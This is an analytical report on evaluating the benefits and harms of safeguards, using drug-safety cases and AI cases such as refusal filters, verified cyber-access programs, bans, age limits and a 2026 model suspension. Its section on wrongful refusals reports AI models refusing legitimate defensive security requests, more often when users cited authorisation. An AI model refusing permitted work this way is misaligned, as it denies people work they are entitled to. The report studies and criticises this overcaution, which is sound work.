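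*Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 63 people about four other drugs. Just over half had trouble getting the medicine for reasons other than insurance. One patient waited almost a month for a first prescription, and another could not get infusions without changing doctors. Many others found the programs reassuring.

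Both studies probably understate the harm, because they included only doctors who prescribed the drugs and patients who managed to get them, or those patients' carers. A doctor who avoided clozapine because of the paperwork could not take part. An AI developer that surveys its current users about an identity check will likewise miss everyone the check turned away.

### The dispute over antidepressant warnings

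A safeguard can also cause harm by frightening people. In 2003 the FDA began warning that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, and in 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Its analysis of 24 trials had found such thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of children and adolescents on the drugs and 2% on placebo, but no suicides.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) used an interrupted time series with data from 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs were 21.7% above their earlier trend, or about two extra cases per 100,000 adolescents. The study found no change in completed suicides.

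Critics objected to using poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) argued in *Study findings on FDA antidepressant warnings and suicide attempts in young people* that most attempts don't appear under that diagnostic code and that other national data showed no such rise. By Lu and colleagues' own figures, the code captures only about 38% of attempts, and a fifth of the cases it captures are not suicide attempts. These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but that is hard to verify. It is therefore a serious problem that more direct measures of self-harm did not show the same increase.

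*Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2024) reviewed the wider evidence and found that diagnosis and treatment of depression fell after the warnings, doctors did not monitor patients more closely, and poisonings and suicide deaths rose. Some of the reviewers, including Lu and Soumerai, had also worked on the 2014 study. The fall in treatment is well established, but the link to deaths is less certain because the warnings reached the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

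In 2007, well before either paper, the FDA had extended the warning to adults under 25 but added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. That addition addresses the danger of leaving depression untreated, but it can't show whether the warning does more good than harm.

### Wrongful refusals and false alarms in AI

Safeguards on AI models can harm honest users by blocking legitimate requests. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, though all of them had a legitimate purpose.

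| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system in advance | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

Refusals depended heavily on whether a request contained words that attackers also use. Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. In a test on rewritten requests, models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation and 13.7% of the same requests without it. The study did not measure how much harm the refusals caused. Some students may have found the answer elsewhere within a minute, while the same delay could do far more harm to a hospital under attack.

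General filters produce false alarms much less often. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. Even at the lower rate, a service with 100 million daily requests would refuse 50,000 of them. The refusal rate can also be very high for a small profession, such as virologists or security staff, while the average stays this low.

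Campbell recommends that authorisation come from the system rather than from a claim in the user's request. A developer could do this by verifying security professionals and giving them fewer restrictions. That would help those who qualify, but freelancers, students and people without accepted identity documents may be unable to prove who they are.

Identity checks can also put users' personal data at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID images, which the contractor had used to review appeals about users' ages. AI companies that collect government IDs take on the same risk.

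Age checks wrongly restrict some adults and miss some teenagers. Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 teenage users, and its age check classifies 95% of each group correctly. It misses 5,000 teenagers and restricts the other 95,000, along with 45,000 adults, so nearly a third of restricted users are adults.

A safeguard can do harm even when it classifies a user correctly. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Some were probably better off, but others may have lost a source of comfort or moved to a service with fewer protections. To find out, an evaluator would need to follow the teenagers after they leave, because the company's records end at that point.

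### Putting both sides in one account

Suppose a filter stops 50 harmful uses and blocks 10,000 legitimate ones. If each harmful use does damage h and each lost legitimate use costs b, then

net benefit = 50h − 10,000b

The filter is worthwhile only if an average harmful use does more than 200 times as much damage as losing a legitimate use. If a lost legitimate use costs $5, an average harmful use has to do more than $1,000 of damage.

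Both counts need correcting first. If 20 of the 50 harmful uses happen on another model instead and do the same damage, the filter has prevented only 30, and the ratio has to exceed 333. If 4,000 of the blocked users get what they need by asking again, with almost no effort, only 6,000 legitimate uses are lost. With both corrections, the threshold happens to return to 200.

A filter can also pass this test at a setting that is too strict. Suppose the developer could choose a more lenient version:

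| Setting | Harmful uses stopped | Legitimate uses blocked | Ratio needed, compared with no filter | Ratio needed, compared with the next most lenient option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Strict | 50 | 10,000 | 200 | 900 |

The strict filter stops ten more harmful uses than the lenient one but also blocks 9,000 more legitimate uses. If a harmful use does 500 times the damage of a lost legitimate one, the strict filter is better than no filter, but the lenient filter is better than either. Developers should therefore evaluate each tightening of a safeguard separately.

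### Who pays

The calculation so far counts every lost legitimate use equally. Suppose each harmful use would have cost a fraud victim $3,000, and that 100 of the 10,000 blocked requests came from security staff who each lost $2,000 because they responded more slowly to an attack.

| Group | Number of cases | Effect per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud victims | 50 | +$3,000 | +$150,000 |
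| Ordinary users | 9,900 | −$5 | −$49,500 |
| Security staff | 100 | −$2,000 | −$200,000 |
| Everyone | – | – | −$99,500 |

An evaluator who assumed that every blocked request cost $5 would have reported a net benefit of $100,000. Listing the groups separately corrects that total and also shows how the filter could be improved. If the developer could exempt the security staff without letting any fraudsters through, the filter's net benefit would be $100,500.

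A safeguard that reduces harm overall can also distribute its own harms unfairly. Many people of African and Middle Eastern descent naturally have low neutrophil counts that do them no harm. Until 2015, the rules for prescribing clozapine applied the same neutrophil cut-offs to everyone, which according to the FDA kept many African Americans from starting or continuing the drug. Even if the cut-offs saved lives overall, these patients lost access to treatment because of low counts that did not indicate danger.

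Harm that a safeguard fails to prevent is easier to see than harm that the safeguard causes. When a patient dies of neutropenia, doctors can trace the death to clozapine, and the public may blame the regulator. When a patient relapses because a form was late, any resulting death or hospital stay looks like an effect of schizophrenia. AI developers probably face a similar imbalance, since a crime committed with their model can become a news story, while a security worker who gets no help usually leaves without complaining. Someone outside the team that runs a safeguard should therefore measure the harm it causes and publish both the total and a breakdown by group.

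## Which methods fit which AI safeguards

How an outsider should measure a safeguard depends on whom it affects and who holds the records. The table lists five common AI safeguards, each with an outcome close to harm and the best comparison a developer could realistically arrange.

| Safeguard | Outcome to measure | Best feasible comparison | Main bias | Data, and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
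| Identity-checked access | Attacks by approved users, and security flaws that defenders fix | Approved applicants admitted now or later, by lottery | Rejected applicants turn to other models | Applications and logs (developer), fixes and breaches (the applicants) |
| Filters | Later fraud or attacks by users whom the filter flags | A random holdout, for milder harms only | Blocked users switch accounts or models | Flags (developer), losses (banks and police) |
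| Account bans | Further misuse by the same person on any service | Users just above and just below the score that triggers a ban | Returning users look like new ones | Scores and payment details (developers) |
| Usage policy | Share of accounts that break a rule, from random audits | Enforcement that starts at different times in different regions | A new policy changes what counts as a breach | Conversations (developer or business customer) |
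| Age limit | Harm to all teenagers, including those who leave | Regions where the limit starts at different times | Teenagers disappear from the company's records | Surveys and health records (schools, health services) |

### Identity-checked access

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that verified professionals could apply for looser filters at one of three levels. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules. Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals with a government ID. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and each can have up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and each can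 have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

OpenAI started a similar program in February 2026, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI says on the application form for its current program, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks and other safeguards "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", but it gives no figures.

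The closest thing to a published result comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its strongest cyber model. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. This count is a process indicator, since a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

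An evaluator has to decide what to compare an identity-check program with. Suppose attackers would carry out 60 attacks a year if the developer blocked everyone, 100 if it gave everyone access, and 65 if it gave access only to users who passed identity checks. The program prevents 35 attacks a year compared with open access but adds five compared with a complete block. A developer will naturally prefer to quote the first number. The program may still be better than a complete block if defenders use their access to prevent more than five other attacks a year.

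Comparing approved applicants with rejected ones would be misleading. OpenAI considers how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity, so the people it approves would probably do better even without access. A lottery among approved applicants avoids this problem, but it can't show what rejected applicants do next. Some will have an alternative, such as an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 government test in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed it in six or seven.

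Some rule changes make comparisons easier. OpenAI required individual users to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026, while organisations followed a separate process. OpenAI could compare the change in hijacked accounts between the two groups. Anthropic will tighten its sign-in rules for Defense Access on 15 December, but Red Team Access already has stricter ones. Anthropic still has a few days to record a baseline before the change.

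Serious misuse in biology may be too rare to count, so evaluators could measure how often approved users work on something outside the projects they described.

### Filters on prompts and answers

When Anthropic brought its Fable 5 model back on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it added a filter against a weakness that Amazon researchers had reported. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The announcement contains no estimate of the filter's effect on harm. The filter may have had little harm to prevent, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

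Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A randomised holdout suits these requests well. The company could let a random tenth of them through, with monitoring, and compare what the two groups of users do later. If the margin catches almost no attackers, Anthropic could shrink it and stop blocking many honest programmers. It should not run a holdout on clearly dangerous requests.

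Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so evaluators should check whether users get what they wanted there.

### Account bans

Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity is among the most detailed public reports on such bans. It describes what the users did before the ban, but a ban can only prevent what they would have done afterwards. In its work on scam centres, OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. This is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't measure harm prevented either. A scammer may use one conversation to defraud many people, so the losses caused could still exceed the losses avoided.

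Neither company appears to have published the share of banned users who stopped. A developer could estimate that share for users near the score that triggers a ban, if it can recognise people by payment card or verified identity. To find out whether banned users moved to a competitor, developers would have to share some of those identifiers with each other or with a trusted intermediary. That would still miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model.

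### Written usage policies

Anthropic's usage policy still applies to people in its verification program. Every level forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious intent. Attackers can get around that last rule by not stating their intent, so the policy also needs enforcement. The state-sponsored group that used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025 misrepresented its work as defensive, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an estimate of how much harm the policy prevents.

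Evaluators can rarely test a whole policy, but they can test a single rule, such as the requirement that members of the program get separate approval before using it to serve customers. To test this rule, Anthropic could start checking for breaches in some regions before others and audit a random sample of accounts in every region, using the same definition of a breach throughout.

### Age limits

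Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s, which began in November 2025, is a real test case, but no published estimate of its effect is easy to find. A review of research on young people and AI found no study of a safeguard after users had adapted to it, which suggests that the lack of an estimate is normal.

Repeated surveys in schools could show what happens to teenagers after they leave the chatbot. They would need to cover all teenagers, not just former users, and the limit would have to start earlier in some regions than others.

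### The June 2026 suspension

The US government briefly created what looked like a natural experiment, an event that changes people's access to something for reasons unrelated to a study. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the order that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

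The order's definition of a foreign national left out lawful US residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Open to a few trusted partners |
| 12–26 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
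| 26–30 June | Off for everyone | Back for a list of US organisations |
| From 1 July | Back, with an extra filter | Access restored |

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, US users would have kept access and could have served as an imperfect comparison group. Because Anthropic switched off the models for everyone, the only possible comparison was over time, with three days of data from before the suspension.

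An evaluator could instead compare the 18 days without Fable 5 with the 18 days after it returned. By the formula for rare incidents, detecting that the suspension halved attacks would require about 46 attacks in the period with the model. But one well-protected model is unlikely to account for half of all attacks. If the suspension reduced attacks by 5%, the evaluator would need about 6,100. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers in late June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), and Fable 5 came back with a different filter. Either change could distort the comparison.

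Fable 5's safeguards were also on when the government intervened, so even a perfect comparison would have measured only the uplift that remained despite them, not the harm they had prevented.

The suspension was better suited to studying displacement. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the company could have followed users whose cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 had triggered a filter and counted how many sent similar requests to Opus 4.8. Other developers could have looked for a jump in such requests after 12 June. Anthropic required 30-day retention of data from Fable 5, so the records it needed from the first three days could have been gone by mid-July unless it made an exception.

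The government let listed organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before others, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Researchers could have compared how quickly these organisations and those still waiting fixed security flaws, but the head start was short and the government chose who got it.

No published study seems to have attempted any of these comparisons. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post by the security company Immersive Labs, asserts that demand shifted to open-weight models. It cites a 30% rise in the share price of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that released a model during the suspension. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they are very weak evidence of where attackers went.

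### A model evaluation plan

Suppose a developer has approved 800 security teams for a program like Red Team Access and wants to know whether to keep it. Anthropic's reviews for that level were running past their two-week target in late 2026 because of high demand, so some teams would be waiting anyway. The developer could publish this plan before admitting anyone:

1. For three months before launch, record how quickly each team fixes critical flaws and how often the ordinary filters block its work.
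2. Choose one main outcome, which here is whether a team fixes its oldest known critical flaw within 60 days. The program passes if the share of teams that do so rises by a statistically significant amount and by at least five percentage points, and if the audit in step 4 finds no misuse.
3. Hold a lottery that admits 400 teams immediately and the other 400 after 60 days.
4. Once all teams are in, have reviewers examine the activity of 300 randomly chosen teams, without knowing which ones the automatic monitoring has flagged.
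5. Follow what rejected applicants do on the standard models, and ask incident investigators to record which AI model attackers used in a random sample of cases.
6. Have an outside group run the lottery and analyse the results. The developer can ask it to remove security secrets, but can't stop publication or change the conclusions.
7. Set a date twelve months after launch to expand, revise or end the program. An inconclusive result counts as a failure to meet the threshold, and a much more capable model triggers an earlier review.

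If 40% of teams would fix the flaw in time without the program and 50% would with it, the study needs about 388 teams in each group, so 400 per group is just enough. If the audit finds no misuse among 300 teams, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the misuse rate, or eight of the 800 teams.

Breaches would be a better outcome to measure than fixes, but they are too rare for a study of this size. If 5% of teams had a breach each year and the program halved that rate, the study would need about 900 teams in each group, and one group would have to wait a year for the program. That wait seems hard to justify when it could leave those teams exposed.

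The plan is also much better at measuring the benefit to defenders than the harm from misuse. Teams still waiting have no special access that they could abuse, so the lottery can't show whether the identity checks keep attackers out. The developer has to rely on the audit for that, and the upper bound of eight teams covers only misuse that the reviewers would recognise.

### Who can require an evaluation

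Developers could adopt such a plan voluntarily, but they have little reason to publish a result that might embarrass them. The laws that come closest to requiring one are built around safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, summarise two of them:

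- The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria for managing risk.
- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. It remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

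As Stelling and colleagues describe them, these duties concern how a company manages risk and don't require it to show that a safeguard reduced harm. The Californian fine may also encourage companies to make vague promises, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. By contrast, the FDA's assessment plans listed the data clearly, but the agency could not enforce the plans.

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers wanted each company to state how much risk it accepts and set a measurable target for its safeguards that would keep risk below that level. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it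 accepts, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a defined limit on risk, nobody can tell whether a filter that blocks 99% of test attacks is good enough.

The researchers graded what companies had promised. Some companies may do more than their frameworks require and others less, so the scores don't show whether any company's safeguards meet its own targets. The scores date from December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks. The researchers found that some past revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

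The US government has influenced access much more directly. Before it let organisations use Mythos 5 again, the Commerce Secretary determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and the government could have made an evaluation a condition of access. But its power to do this is uncertain. Harvard Law Review doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and a Commerce official told Congress that the June order had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). A separate June executive order lets the government vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it describes participation as voluntary. Such vetting also can't measure harm that happens after release.

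A clearer rule would require developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for evaluating each major access program, including the comparison they will use, and then to publish the results.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

The privacy objection to random audits is especially serious for security teams, whose requests may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic requires most members of its verification program to let it keep their data, but exempts some organisations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer system, in public testing since November, that looks for misuse across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. Auditors might reduce the privacy risk by also working inside the customer's cloud and taking away only counts. They would still need to read some conversations that the system had not flagged,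 to learn about the misuse it misses.

Developers also worry that publishing a safeguard's technical details will help people defeat it. They can keep those details confidential and still publish how many people were in each group and what happened to them. Outside analysts can check the rest under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement doesn't let the developer block the result.

The law limits how developers can test safeguards against child sexual abuse material. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that US law forbids developers to generate this material, even to test a filter, and that developers generally can't train on it either. Some developers test related but legal content instead, and others avoid testing. Reporting hotlines and police can hold the material, so evaluators need to work with them. Kale and colleagues also want lawmakers to let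 vetted institutions test models securely.

Hotline counts alone would be a poor outcome measure. The main US hotline received more than 440,000 reports related to AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. A jump that large may partly reflect changes in reporting. Regular surveys of victims would be a steadier measure. In one survey that Kale and colleagues cite, 1 in 17 American teenagers said that someone had made deepfake nude images of them.

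Researchers need to connect a developer's logs with records of harm that the developer never sees. An independent body could match coded identifiers from a developer and a bank, then give researchers a file without names. The matching would fail for many victims, because a bank knows which account received the money but not which AI account was used to write the scam messages. It would work better for verified users, whose legal identity the developer and the bank both know.

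The objection that evaluations cost too much is strongest for small companies and small programs. A program with 25 users is too small for a randomised trial, and its developer would do better to review every user. A large developer already has the logs and often releases features in stages, so much of its expense is staff to run audits and follow up on harm. It also already pays for filters that turn away honest customers. A reasonable compromise would be to require full evaluations only for safeguards that affect many people or guard against severe harm, and to let smaller developers rely on results from similar systems.
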